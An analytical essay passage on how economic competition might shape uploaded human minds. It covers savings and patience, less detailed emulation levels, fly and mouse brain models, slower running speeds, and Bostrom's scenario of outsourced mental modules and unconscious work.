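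Attitudes to risk would evolve too. A venture that multiplies the stake by 1.8 or 0.4 with equal probability gains 10 per cent on average. But a lineage that stakes everything, and has one good round and one bad one, is left with 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 of its wealth. Its wealth grows fastest in the long run, by about 1 per cent a round, if it stakes about a fifth each time. Someone whose satisfaction rose with the logarithm of her wealth would choose this stake, because maximising the average logarithm also maximises long-run growth. Hanson therefore expects uploads to have roughly logarithmic attitudes to risks that are independent from one short period to the next.

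All the lineage's bets in this example depend on the same outcome. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* distinguishes such risks, which hit a whole population at once, from risks that hit individuals separately. If a thousand copies each staked a thousandth of the lineage's wealth on separate ventures, the total would grow by close to 10 per cent a round, and the lineage would do well to stake everything.

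Separate risks also explain why Hanson expects uploads to be calm about deletion. Suppose a new copy costs $10 and has a one in ten chance of earning $200. A thousand such copies cost $10,000 and bring in about $20,000, but about 900 of them run out of money and lose their machines. Many people would refuse to make the copies because they would see 900 deaths. Others might compare each failure to forgetting a party after drinking too much, since the failed copy loses only its experiences since the copying. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread. This seems one of his safer predictions, because it requires only that some ventures be profitable even when most copies fail.

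Hanson's prediction about logarithmic preferences is less secure. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) forecast "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", where Bayesians are people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. He relied on a 1992 paper in which Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that markets favour investors with logarithmic preferences. *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* notes that this result holds if all investors save at the same rate.

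*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) finds that when investors choose how much to save, their attitudes to risk don't affect who survives if total output is bounded and people can trade claims on every possible event. Survival then depends on patience and accurate beliefs. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy, the less risk-averse investor survives. The case that selection favors patience is therefore stronger than the case that it favors any particular attitude to risk.

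### Cheap workers and good savers

Hanson's essay describes the winning uploads first as the people willing to work for the lowest wages, and elsewhere as those who earn the highest long-run return on their wealth. The low-wage description led Hughes to ask, in their debate, how the scenario differed from a radical Social Darwinism that would eliminate any upload who might want a union or a minimum wage. Hanson answered that he was forecasting, not recommending.

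Both descriptions can be right at different stages. While wages far exceed the cost of hardware, every extra copy makes a profit, and willingness to live on little matters a great deal, as it did for the two uploaded lawyers.

Once the wage has fallen to the cost of hardware, a copy that lives on its wage can save nothing. The lineage then grows only through its property, at the rate

*g* = *s* × *r*

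where *r* is the return on the property and *s* is the fraction of that return the lineage saves. If *r* is 5 per cent, a lineage that saves everything grows by 5 per cent, and one that spends a fifth on frills grows by 4 per cent. These are the growth rates in the earlier example, so the saver could go from 1 per cent of all compute to half of it in 480 periods without working harder or for less.

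Accepting even lower wages would only do harm at this stage. An upload who copied herself when the wage was $8 a year and the hardware cost $10 a year would lose $2 a year on each copy. With savings of $1 million, she could run 100,000 copies for five years. Other lineages might rent her the machines during that time.

The largest lineage could also differ from the wealthiest. One lineage might supply nearly all the workers and own nothing, while another owned nearly all the machines but had few members because it didn't think life at subsistence was worth living. Hanson expects wealth and population to go together in the long run, since wealth can buy copies, but this requires owners to want copies. If most owners preferred to spend their wealth on something else, we could infer little about who controlled the economy from which kind of upload was most common.

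### Patient savers with different goals

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that competition need not favour owners with selfish goals. Suppose one lineage wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first began spending on happiness at once, the second would outgrow it and end up with almost everything. The first can foresee this, so it too saves and expands, or makes an agreement that stops the other from expanding.

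With a 5 per cent return, both lineages would have about 131 times their original wealth after a hundred periods. They have the same *g*, so neither gains on the other. A third lineage that wanted to enjoy its wealth now would shrink relative to both. Competition would thus select for patience but would not favour one patient lineage's goals over another's.

Christiano argues that the future will probably be more altruistic than the present. He thinks that people who care about the distant future mostly want good things for others, while people who care about their own near future spend early and so lose influence. Selfishness might last longer among uploads than this implies, because an upload who expected to run for thousands of years could be both selfish and patient.

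If Christiano is right, Hanson may have predicted how uploads would behave during the competition but not what they would want. A lineage could give up every luxury, copy itself only for profit and calmly delete failed copies, all to serve some distant purpose that Hanson never mentions. Observers could not infer that purpose from the lineage's behaviour until it began to spend its wealth.

Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so those with a direct urge to eat, fight and breed have outcompeted any that would have had to reason their way to doing these things. People plan better, but they can't reliably pass on their values. For example, a founder who wants a charity to last for generations has to hire staff, whose values gradually pull the charity back towards those of the general population.

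Copying would largely remove the second obstacle for uploads but not the first, because an upload still has a human brain's impulses and lapses of will. An upload that loves work and growth for their own sake will probably work better after a thousand years than one that finds them tedious but puts up with them for a good cause. Selection among uploads with human psychology may therefore favour some final goals over others simply because they make the necessary work pleasant.

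### When patience is not enough

The argument works best when savings are secure, goals are stable and nothing in those goals requires spending now. But a lineage might insist that every copy have a comfortable life, or refuse to delete any copy that wants to keep running, and both commitments require spending now. If these scruples reduce its growth by one percentage point, it falls behind at the rate calculated earlier, however patient it is. Two lineages with the same final goal can therefore fare very differently if only one limits the means it will use.

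Goals can also drift. Suppose a lineage's wealth grows by 5 per cent a period, but in each period copies whose goals have changed take control of 1 per cent of the wealth still serving the original goal. That wealth then grows by only 1.05 × 0.99 − 1 = 3.95 per cent a period. In a lineage that grew by 4 per cent with no drift, the wealth serving the original goal would grow faster.

Keeping goals fixed may itself put a lineage at a disadvantage. In the comments on his post, Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. But he thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. A reader replied that the value-stable minds humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. On the figures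 above, a lineage could give up about one point of growth to prevent the drift without falling behind. If preventing it reduced growth by more than that, the reader would be right.

Theft has a more drastic effect on what selection favours. Collins (2011) observes in *Consumption and fitness* that Hansson and Stuart implicitly assume savers can protect their property and hand it down. If thieves took 2 per cent of a lineage's savings each period, a 5 per cent return would shrink to 2.9 per cent, and skill at stealing or guarding property could matter more than thrift.

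Uploads can also be stolen. Hanson warns that pirates who obtained one copy could make millions more and force them to work. The victim's type would then become common because thieves found it useful, regardless of her own goals or her lineage's savings.

Even in an honest market, sensible savers can lose out to over-optimistic investors. Blume and Easley report that if people can't trade claims on every event, over-optimistic investors may bid up asset prices until the returns look poor to better-informed investors. The better-informed then reasonably spend more and save less, and their share of wealth can shrink to nothing.

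Crawford accepts for the sake of argument that patient people gain influence, and asks which of them would gain most. In his example, 1 per cent of a population cares about the long-term future and has decent values, 0.2 per cent consists of patient fanatics, and everyone else is short-sighted. He uses the replicator equation with a growth rate of 1.5 for the decent group, 1.8 for the fanatics and 1 for everyone else. The decent group's share rises to just over 20 per cent and then falls as the fanatics take over. Crawford uses the example to argue that nobody has good grounds for saying which patient group would grow fastest, and he does not claim that fanatics would really keep such an advantage.

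He also doubts that patient people would always beat short-sighted ones. People who care only about the near future may still seize power or make lasting changes to institutions, while those who worry about distant consequences may hesitate. This is a serious gap in Christiano's case, because a single seizure of power could undo centuries of saving.

### The first few dozen uploads

Selection can only work on the people available, and there might be very few first uploads. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared competition between firms to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing.

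According to Hanson, the first people uploaded would have a lasting lead if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if hardware were so cheap that the earliest uploads could run very fast. They would then have more experience, lower costs and a track record when later uploads arrived. He thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill nearly every kind of job. He also thinks delay would increase their advantage, because computers would keep getting cheaper. Many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if the law made it easier to get permission to dissect and experiment on their brains.

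Such a small group could easily lack the values that selection would otherwise spread. If one person in a hundred would accept life at subsistence, there is a 70 per cent chance that a random group of 36 would include no such person. Wages might then fall only to the lowest level that any founder would accept, until somebody willing to work for less was uploaded. Investors would have a strong incentive to look for such a person, so the founders would probably not be a random sample.

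A better-suited latecomer might also need a very long time to catch up. If she started as one upload in a billion and her lineage grew by 5 per cent a period while everyone else's grew by 4, her lineage would need about 2,170 periods to equal the rest of the population in number. In an economy that doubled every three weeks, that would take roughly seven years, during which the rest of the economy would have to double more than 120 times. Even starting from a single gram of hardware, it would end up with thousands of times the mass of the Sun. Growth would stop long before that, so a small advantage could not displace the founders during the boom. To overtake them, the latecomer would need a much larger advantage, or her lineage would have to keep gaining after growth had stopped, when any machine it added would have to come from someone else.

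## Whether cheaper, less exact uploads would win

A latecomer could overtake the founders quickly if she did the same work on a fraction of the compute. One way to do this is to leave out some of the detail of her original brain, which lowers her emulation fidelity but not her copying accuracy.

### Output per unit of compute

Suppose a full upload needs 100 units of compute and produces 100 units of work, while a reduced version needs 20 and produces 60. Each reduced upload produces less, but an employer with 10,000 units of compute can run either 100 full uploads, which produce 10,000 units of work, or 500 reduced ones, which produce 30,000.

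If a unit of compute rents for $1, a reduced upload covers its costs as long as a unit of work sells for at least 33 cents. Competition between reduced uploads pushes the price down to about that level. The full upload then earns $33, a third of the $100 it owes in rent.

The crudest version would not necessarily win. If a further cut reduced each upload's compute to 10 units and its output to 20, 1,000 such uploads would produce only 20,000 units of work. Cuts increase total output as long as each one reduces an upload's compute by a larger proportion than its output.

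When uploads earn barely enough to pay for the compute they run on, even a slight difference in efficiency matters. If a trimmed version of an upload gets 1 per cent more work out of each unit of compute, competition lowers the price of work until the full version earns about 1 per cent less than the rent on its compute. Only a lineage that owned property could cover that gap for long.

Copying adds to the incentive to find savings. As with training, copies can share the cost of scanning a brain and of research on how to simplify it, but each must rent its own hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a budget of $100 billion for mapping a whole human brain, or $100 a copy if a billion copies split it. If hardware costs each copy $1 a year, a 1 per cent saving across a billion copies is worth $10 million a year. Hanson expects low upload wages to push software engineers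 back towards getting the most performance out of their machines, and the software that runs uploads would be an obvious place to start.

### Eleven levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), lists eleven levels at which a computer could model a brain. They adapted the list from one John Fiala presented at an Oxford workshop in 2007. From level 4 downwards, each level includes everything in the level above and adds finer detail. The processing figures are for running a human brain at normal speed.

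| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 |
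| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where the complexes sit inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

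At level 5, for example, they divide the brain's cells into 10^15 compartments and update each one 10,000 times a second, allowing 1,000 operations per update. They describe all the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

Moving from level 5 to level 4 cuts the processing by a factor of 10,000. A level 4 upload that did only a hundredth of the work of a level 5 upload would still produce a hundred times as much per unit of processing. However, memory falls by only a fifth, so the saving would be modest if memory made up most of the rent. Sandberg and Bostrom also extrapolated hardware prices and estimated that a million dollars would buy enough processing for level 4 some time between 2019 and 2042, and for level 5 between 2033 and 2068, depending on whether they used price trends for supercomputers or ordinary computers.

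*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10^19 operations per second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. That is fairly close to the requirements for level 4, with ten times the processing and less memory.

Whether modelling the brain at a higher, less detailed level loses anything depends on what physicists call scale separation. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because small variations in the currents don't change the ones and zeros. Turbulent water has no such separation, so predicting the large eddies requires modelling the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level, and they accept that uploading would be infeasible if it did not.

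They also suggest that a model is accurate enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Two runs of the same brain from the same state would drift apart, so the behaviour of such a model would be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done. Finer detail costs money and makes no difference to the person. If level 4 is accurate enough, an uploaded lawyer could move there from level 5, save nearly all her processing costs and be as much like her original as before. Competition would therefore start to change people only once it favoured models with errors larger than this noise.

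In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that uploading would require something between level 4 and level 6. Two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, but that mature emulations could mostly run at levels 4 and 5. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can leave out. If so, the first uploads would include a lot of unnecessary detail, and their owners could save a lot of computing power before any upload had to lose an ability.

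### What fly and mouse models show

Zanichelli and colleagues write in their report that it is still unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and they call the question central. The best evidence so far comes from a 2024 model of the fruit fly brain by Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the report, and other colleagues. The model has more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a wiring map of a single fly. Each model neuron simply adds up its incoming signals, which leak away over time, and fires when the total is high enough. Shiu's group classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory according to the neurotransmitter it probably uses. They used a single number for the whole brain to set how strongly each synapse acts, and tuned it on a known feeding circuit.

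This model is simple, roughly at level 4, yet 91 per cent of its 164 predictions agreed with experiments, most of which concerned feeding and grooming the antennae. For these circuits, the wiring and a rough idea of which neurons excite which seem nearly enough.

But the model leaves out a lot. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it has no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It treats neuromodulators such as dopamine as if they only excited their targets, when they can alter how whole circuits respond. Hanson's example of what a proto-upload might get wrong was the hormonal regulation of emotions. A model that reduces the brain's chemistry to excitation and inhibition can predict when a fly extends its proboscis, but that is little reason to think a human upload built the same way would stay sane.

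The model also hasn't been shown to reproduce an individual. Mapping a brain destroys it, so the experiments had to use other flies, and the results show only that the model behaves like a typical fly. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as an easier goal than emulating one particular brain. Employers would care about the difference, because a lawyer's knowledge of contract law is in the details that distinguish her brain from other people's. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between animals of the same age, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who consider it unclear how much this matters for simulation. Perhaps a simulated worm doesn't need an exact copy of one animal's wiring, because worms have so little individuality.

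Eon Systems has connected a model of 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent (132)*, a technology newsletter from Envisioning, calls this apparently the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours, and reports that Eon plans to attempt a mouse next. The web edition of the brain emulation report discloses that Shiu holds equity in Eon. But lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right, because another group trained an ordinary artificial neural network to make a simulated fly walk, fly and turn rapidly without any map of a fly's brain.

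Researchers still lack most of the mouse brain's wiring map. The brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging the whole brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another 7 to 21 billion. Better software has since greatly reduced the cost of corrections.

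Models of parts of the mouse brain show how hard it is to tell which details matter. In 2020 scientists at the Allen Institute built a model of part of the mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. The model's firing rates resembled those of real mice, but a later study found that its electric currents were wrong, and the modellers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas. Critics of large brain models also point out that quite different settings can produce the same overall activity. An employer who judged uploads only by their work would face the same difficulty, because a simplified upload could pass every test the employer thought of and still work differently inside.

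In 2025 another group trained a neural network on recordings from mouse visual cortex, without a wiring map, and it predicted how individual neurons would respond to new videos. The network is a simulation rather than an emulation. It covers only one part of the brain and one kind of task, but it suggests that a substitute that needs less computing power is possible for that task.

### Madness, mistakes and whole people

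The worked example assumes that a less detailed upload is only a less productive worker. If Hanson is right about proto-uploads, output may instead hold up well as detail is removed, then collapse because the mind goes mad. Competition would then push uploads towards the least detail that keeps them sane. Nobody would know that level in advance, so cautious owners would keep some extra detail.

Short-lived copies make this danger smaller. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects such copies to do most of the work, with many tasks taking about an hour. A crude upload that would break down after a week could still do an hour's work and then stop. Only uploads that have to last, such as trainees learning a trade over years, would need enough detail to stay sane that long. But this division of labour requires a way to turn a fully trained mind into a simpler one that keeps the skill, and no one has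 shown how to do that.

Mistakes could matter more. In the example, the reduced upload produces 60 units of work for 20 units of compute. If one period in a hundred includes a mistake that destroys 4,000 units of work, the average loss is 40 units per period. That leaves a net output of 20 units for 20 units of compute, which is no better value than the full upload. A small rise in the error rate could easily lose more work than the saved compute could produce if the upload is a reactor operator or surgeon, but probably not if it drafts routine letters.

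The example also assumes that the work of separate uploads can be added together, so that five reduced uploads can replace three full ones. This is reasonable for sorting parcels. But if a contract contains a trap that only an excellent lawyer would notice, five copies of the same reduced lawyer would all miss it, so hiring more of them wouldn't help the client.

Some customers may want a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an upload that fits its social role so well that, in the extreme case, people who knew the original can't tell which of the two is answering them. A widow who wanted to talk to her husband, or a company that trusted only its founder, might pay for such a close likeness. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive lineages, whose members other uploads know well and prefer to deal with. Other uploads wouldn't at first know what to expect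 from a simplified member of a famous lineage, but it could build a reputation quickly, as large families of identical workers can.

### Running slower instead

An upload that can't afford its full processing costs has an alternative to losing detail. It can run more slowly. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, explains that an upload running at half speed needs half the processing but about the same memory. If *p* is the cost of processing at human speed, *m* the cost of memory and *s* the speed as a multiple of human speed, the upload costs

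*ps* + *m*

Running an upload more slowly saves a lot while processing costs more than memory. Once memory is most of the cost, slowing down further hardly helps. Hanson therefore estimated that the slowest uploads would run at about the speed at which the two costs are equal. From rough figures for the brain's memory and processing, he put this between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. A mind running at that middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

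Running an upload slowly is a very cheap way to keep every detail of a mind, but it doesn't help the upload compete for work. At half speed, the full upload in the example does half as much work for about half the rent. It still produces one unit of work per unit of compute, while the reduced version produces three. Because the cost of memory is fixed, the full upload also does slightly less work per unit of rent as it slows down.

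Running more slowly to keep detail would also isolate an upload. On Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a level 5 upload could use no more processing power than a level 4 upload if it ran 10,000 times more slowly. It would then live through one day while the other lived through 27 years. That might suit someone retired on a small income from property, but a lawyer working at that speed could hardly keep her clients.

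### How far anyone could modify an upload

To run an upload on less computing power by changing how its mind works, someone must find out which parts it can do without. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that complex brains will be too poorly understood when uploads arrive for anyone to usefully reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks. There is some support for this in biology, since evolution, as he noted in 1994, has built the brain largely by leaving old, complex systems alone and wrapping new ones around them.

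A limited set of tweaks could still have a large effect. Hanson supposes that about a thousand useful tweaks will be available by the time wages have fallen close to the cost of hardware. If each raised output per unit of compute by 0.1 per cent and the gains compounded, together they would multiply it by about 2.7. Many tweaks would probably overlap or interfere, so the true figure might be much lower.

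A more basic objection is that people can improve things without understanding them. Breeders produced better cows long before anyone knew about DNA. An engineer could make a random change to an upload, run the result, and keep it if it worked better or restore the saved version if it didn't. Hanson replies that most random changes would do harm. He is very likely right, since the brain is a complicated machine that already works. But the engineer can delete the failures, so the objection depends on how much time and computing it takes to find a change that helps.

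Suppose one change in a thousand raises output by 1 per cent, and an upload's output varies by about 20 per cent between trials. By standard statistics, an engineer would need about 6,300 trials of each change to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, or 6.3 million trials for a thousand changes. If each trial lasted one subjective year and hardware cost $1 a year, the search would cost about $6.3 million. Retesting the few changes that looked good by luck would add little to the cost. Raising the output of a billion uploads by 1 per cent would be worth about $10 million a year, so the search would pay for itself in under eight months.

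These numbers are invented, and others would support Hanson's argument. If only one change in a million were useful, the search would cost $6.3 billion. If some changes caused a breakdown only after twenty years, each trial would have to last that long, and even the smaller search would cost about $126 million, though at a thousand times human speed the trials would take only about a week of calendar time. The engineer would also need millions of copies to agree to experiments that would damage most of them, or an owner who would run the experiments without their consent. So the reply that most changes do harm is a serious argument only if helpful changes are extremely rare or the harm takes a long time to show.

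Hanson's assumption also seems better suited to improving a mind than to making the same mind run on less computing power. Someone who wants an existing lawyer to run on less computing power can give the original and the new version the same problems and measure how far they differ, whereas there is no model to copy for a more creative lawyer. Sandberg and Bostrom propose this kind of test for brain models, with the most detailed model available as a "gold standard" for checking simpler ones. This work currently lacks data because researchers can't record every neuron in a living brain, even a fly's. With one accurate upload, they could record every variable in the program for as long as they liked, then use the recordings to train a less demanding model to do the same thing, one small piece of the brain at a time. Nobody has tried this on a whole brain, and small errors might build up across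 the pieces. But it would not require anyone to understand how the brain produces thought, and it is much less drastic than replacing whole faculties with bought-in modules.

Uploads would also have plenty of subjective time for the work. Hanson suggests that the upload era might last only a year or two of calendar time, with a typical upload running at about a thousand times human speed. Uploaded neuroscientists would therefore have one or two thousand subjective years to study brains that ran as fast as they did and that they could stop, copy and restart. They seem unlikely to find only minor tweaks in that time. Hanson accepted in 1994 that the upload era would end once people could modify minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of them. His picture of recognisably human uploads may describe only a short early period, even if everything else in it is correct.

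### Where exact uploads keep a market

If removing any detail reduces an upload's output faster than its cost, simpler uploads would not outcompete exact ones. The fly results count slightly against this condition, at least for simple behaviour, but there is no evidence either way for human skills. Memory prices also matter, because if memory came to dominate the rent, a level 4 upload would cost about four fifths as much as a level 5 one, and a modest loss of ability would cancel the saving.

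Otherwise, exact uploads would depend on work where errors are very expensive, where several mediocre workers can't replace one excellent one, or where the customer wants a specific person. Such work might pay very well, but exact uploads would keep it only until someone produced a simplified version with an equally good record, or an artificial intelligence that did the job with even less compute. Demand for a specific person is probably the most secure, but it would support few copies of most people.

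Exact uploads might also be useful as originals. The owners of a lineage of simplified workers could test new simplifications against a complete version, have it learn new trades, and fall back on it if a simplified model proved to have a hidden defect. This would give them a reason to keep an accurate file of the person, which at level 5 takes up about 10,000 terabytes whether or not it is running. But this would not give them a reason to run many copies, since one original could serve a million simplified workers and might need to run only when there was something new to learn.

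## Buying in parts of the mind, and what may be lost

An upload could also cut her costs by giving up whole abilities and paying someone else to supply them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) calls this outsourcing. He writes that unrestrained competition might lead minds to outsource so much of themselves that no conscious being remains, or might leave them conscious but doing nothing except work.

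Both futures are thought experiments, and Bostrom gives no model or probability for either. He uses them against what he calls the "Panglossian view", which holds that evolution will go on producing better things because it has already led from simple replicators to language and reason. He thinks that record is weak evidence, because even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, any observers would be on the remaining planets and would see a long history of success. Even a reliable trend towards complexity might lead to creatures that nobody would value. Since Bostrom argues only for agnosticism, a critic needs some reason to think his two futures unlikely, and can't simply describe a better one.

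### From buying arithmetic to buying decisions

The outsourcing scenario starts with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate a single ability, or module, in an uploaded brain and connect it to modules from other brains. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and some specialise in translating between standards. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts and a language module to express herself. Eventually an executive module scans her goals and manages her assets and personal life. Uploads who would rather do these things themselves pay more for the same result, and over time they lose out to those who outsource.

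Bostrom doesn't calculate the saving, but some of it could come from sharing abilities that would otherwise sit idle. Suppose an upload's mind consists of ten abilities that need 10 units of compute each, and she uses each one a tenth of the time. Ten uploads could take turns using one arithmetic module, which would average 1 unit each. If she replaced her own arithmetic circuits with a share of this module, she would need 91 units instead of 100. If she did the same with all ten abilities, she would need only 10 units, but all that remained of her might be a list of goals and a bank account. Real brains use many abilities at once, so the true saving would be smaller.

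Renting a module need not change a mind. An upload who rented an arithmetic module but kept her own arithmetic circuits could still add by herself, just as people who own calculators can, but she would be paying for both. To save on the circuits, she would have to remove them, and someone would have to know which ones she could spare. If Hanson is right that early upload engineers will manage only a limited set of tweaks, removing circuits might have to wait.

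Low pay could also delay outsourcing. Hanson expected in 1994 that poorly paid uploads would use fewer computers and other aids than well-paid ones, because cheap labour replaces equipment. A module that costs $5 a year and saves a tenth of an uploaded lawyer's time is worth buying if she earns $100,000 a year, but not if she earns $10, because a tenth of her time is then worth only $1. However, the price of the module would probably fall too, because it runs on the same cheap hardware as she does and a billion customers could share the cost of developing it. Low pay therefore seems to protect abilities that few other uploads want to buy, but not widely wanted ones such as arithmetic.

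### Whether a mind comes apart

Bostrom himself raises the most obvious objection, which is that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might have to fit the executive module. Standardisation could then fail almost completely, and the most efficient unit might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. In the example above, an upload saves 9 units by outsourcing arithmetic. If exchanging signals with the rented module takes more than 9 units, she does better to keep her own circuits.

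Economists have studied this problem in companies. Bostrom refers to the literature that began with Ronald Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist when their managers could buy every service on the market. Coase answered that using a market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a contract. A firm grows until doing one more task in-house costs as much as buying it. The same reasoning would imply that a mind has an efficient size, but not that this is the size of a human mind.

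Bostrom replies that he sees no compelling reason to be confident that it is. Human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology. A brain can't copy one of its modules, exchange high-bandwidth signals with parts of another brain, or adopt a structure that nerve cells can't form. Without these limits, the most efficient designs might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or minds as complex as ours but organised in a radically different way. There might be no niche left for human-type minds.

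This reply establishes a possibility, which is all that Bostrom claims. Copying makes the possibility more serious than it would be for a population of separate individuals. If each person's brain organises language in its own way, a module that fits one person won't fit the next, and fitting one to each person might cost too much. But a billion new copies of one lawyer all have the same brain. If fitting a module to her cost $1 billion, each copy would have to contribute only $1. A lineage could therefore outsource on a large scale even if no standard worked across different people. The copies' brains would become less alike with experience, so the method would suit copies that run for an hour better than those that run for decades.

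Outsourcing might also stop partway. An upload who wants to know 17 per cent of 4,200 needs to send and receive very little information. But a decision about whether to leave her husband may draw on almost everything she remembers, so she would have to transmit a large part of her mind to get good advice. Uploads would then outsource arithmetic long before judgement. Bostrom's executive module avoids this problem by reading her goals directly, but it is also the most speculative part of his scenario. His worst outcome requires uploads to outsource nearly everything, and the later steps look harder than the early ones.

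Swapping modules would create variation for selection to act on, which exact copying does not. A mind made of twenty modules, each available from three suppliers, could take about 3.5 billion forms. Bostrom warns that recombining modules could have unexpected effects even if every module is copied without error. It would be hard for such a mind to keep resembling any particular person. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his later view that minds which outsource much of their thinking become less and less distinct as individuals. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* imagines that copying memories would similarly replace separate persons with a mass of consciousnesses that share most of their past.

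### Work that nobody experiences

Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, and he thinks most people would value an alien mind if it were conscious. He worries that whatever wins the competition may not be conscious. People generally value a company only for what it does for its staff, owners and customers, and they see no harm in closing one that serves nobody. They also don't think a neurosurgeon harms anyone by removing a diseased part of a brain if the rest works better without it. An economy of modules and colonies of modules might consist entirely of things like companies and parts of brains. It could be rich and technically brilliant but "uninhabited", because nobody would be there to benefit.

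Competition can remove consciousness only if the same work can be done without it, and more cheaply. If no unconscious system could negotiate a contract as well as a conscious lawyer, her employer would have to keep employing somebody conscious. If the processing that the work required also produced consciousness at no extra cost, no competitor could save money by leaving it out.

Whether these conditions hold depends partly on what consciousness is. On the biological theories that rule out a conscious upload, consciousness is already lost when people are scanned, so competition among uploads cannot remove it. On functionalist theories, an exact upload is conscious, and so is any other program with the same causal organisation. An engineer who wanted unconscious work would have to find a different organisation that gave the same results. Pocket calculators show that this is possible for arithmetic,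 which people do with conscious effort, but they are poor evidence about negotiation or research, which may use most of a conscious worker's mind at once.

The evolution of consciousness doesn't settle whether unconscious designs would be more efficient either. Consciousness may have evolved because it was useful, or as a by-product of something else that was. In both cases natural selection was working with nerve cells, and Bostrom doubts that what was useful under those conditions must remain useful under others. But a different design might equally need consciousness more. His scenario requires the most efficient organisation for each kind of work to be unconscious, and nobody can yet say how likely that is.

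If consciousness did disappear, the uploads' behaviour might not show it. Hanson points out that an accurate upload must act as if it feels, because it acts like the original brain, and that many people will therefore believe that it does feel. A language module trained on the speech of conscious people would presumably keep producing sentences about feelings after the parts that produced the feelings were gone. Employers who paid only for results would have no reason to check. Even the uploads' friends might not notice, particularly if they had outsourced their own judgement of character.

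Hanson's later forecasts mostly leave this question aside. In Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan accused him of tacitly assuming in *The Age of Em* that uploads are just as human as the reader. Caplan cited how little the book says about the lives of biological humans, and argued that an undecided writer would have divided it evenly between humans and uploads. The complaint doesn't affect the economics, since wages depend on what uploads do, but it does affect whether Hanson can conclude that the outcome is good, because workers who look happy but feel nothing add no happiness to the world.

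### Companies without people

A whole economy might lose its purpose in a similar way. In *Book Review*, an essay on *The Age of Em* for his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms. Later its shareholders are banks run by algorithms, and its batteries go into lorries that carry materials to other automated companies. Each replacement is profitable, but eventually the economy grows without benefiting anyone. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, drawing on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, and he thinks Hanson's uploads would be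 an early stage of it.

The last step is the weakest part of this story, because somebody has to own the banks. An owner who wants a yacht, or happy descendants, can let machines do all the work and still direct the profits. For the last step to happen, the owners would have to die out, lose control, or come to want growth for its own sake. Competition might push them towards one of these outcomes, because a company with nobody to pay can reinvest everything it earns and outgrow one that pays for its owner's yachts. But a patient owner could reinvest just as much and spend the money on her own goals later, as Christiano argued about altruists.

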